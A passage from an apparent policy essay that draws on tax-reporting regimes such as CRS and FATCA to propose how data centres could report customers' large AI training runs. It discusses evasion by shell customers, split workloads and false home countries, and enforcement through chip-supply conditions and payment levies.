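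Auditors could inspect the code, which neither the seller nor the power company can do. But the developer normally chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor would need a licence that the regulator could revoke. Insurers seem less promising. They could require an audit before covering a site, but the largest developers can afford to go without cover, and a secret training run may never cause a loss that an insurer has to pay.

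Birkenfeld's disclosures about UBS suggest that the developer's employees may be the best substitute for a bank as a source of information. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Governments could offer a similar reward for reporting undisclosed training runs. It would work much less well in a haven whose government supported the project and could imprison anyone who reported it.

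### Shell customers, split workloads and false homes

The CRS makes banks identify who controls investment companies, but not who controls ordinary trading companies. Almost any customer of a data centre would look like an ordinary trading company, so an AI agreement would have to apply the check to all large customers. The American rule goes further than the CRS. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it covers companies whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and customers from elsewhere that train or supply models for such companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

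Splitting money among ten banks does not help a tax evader, because the CRS has no minimum balance for individuals and the same tax office receives all ten reports. Reporting on computing would need some minimum, which a developer could exploit. If each provider reported only customers above 800,000 chip-hours a year, a developer could spread a run of 8 million chip-hours over eleven providers and appear in no report. With the lower threshold of 80,000, it would need about a hundred providers. The home regulator would still have to add the reports together, so every provider would have to identify the customer in the same way, as banks do with tax numbers.

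A single training run is also technically harder to split than a deposit. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes that large runs need their chips in the same place. Scher and Thiergart expect this to change and think several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. The 80,000 chip-hour threshold would still catch sites of that size within a day if their providers reported.

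A false home is the hardest of the three to deal with. A developer could register in a country with no AI regulator while its engineers worked in Paris, much as tax evaders use residence permits they have bought. Providers could question such customers more closely, as the OECD told banks to do. Under the CRS, a bank that finds a customer resident in two countries reports to both, and a provider could likewise report to the country of registration, the parent company's country and the country where most of the staff work. If the developer really had moved everything to a country outside the agreement, no home government would act on the report, so the provider would have to refuse the customer.

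### What would replace FATCA's withholding tax

For data centres, the nearest equivalent of FATCA's 30 percent deduction from foreign banks' American income is the loss of chip supplies. WilmerHale and Katten read the November rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a violation if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. Under either reading, a careful supplier would probably not ship the chips.

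This resembles FATCA in that a data centre that hides one customer loses access to new chips for all of them. But a finished data centre can run for years without new chips, so the threat would work best against growing providers.

The condition would also have to cover every foreign customer, but the United States has moved away from worldwide chip controls. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule formally repealed an earlier system of worldwide licences, but it imposes new licence requirements on large hosts, among them Brazil, Malaysia and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates. Exporters would therefore have an existing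 procedure for demanding reports if Washington wanted them.

A levy on payments would hurt existing data centres sooner. Members could require their companies to withhold 30 percent of what they pay to any provider that does not report its foreign customers. Suppose a provider earns $480 million a year, half of it from customers in member states, and a developer with a forbidden project pays it another $50 million. The levy would take $72 million a year, unless the customers in member states left for a provider that reports. Either way, the provider would earn more by reporting and giving up the developer. But each member would have to pass a law, and a provider with no customers in member states would lose nothing.
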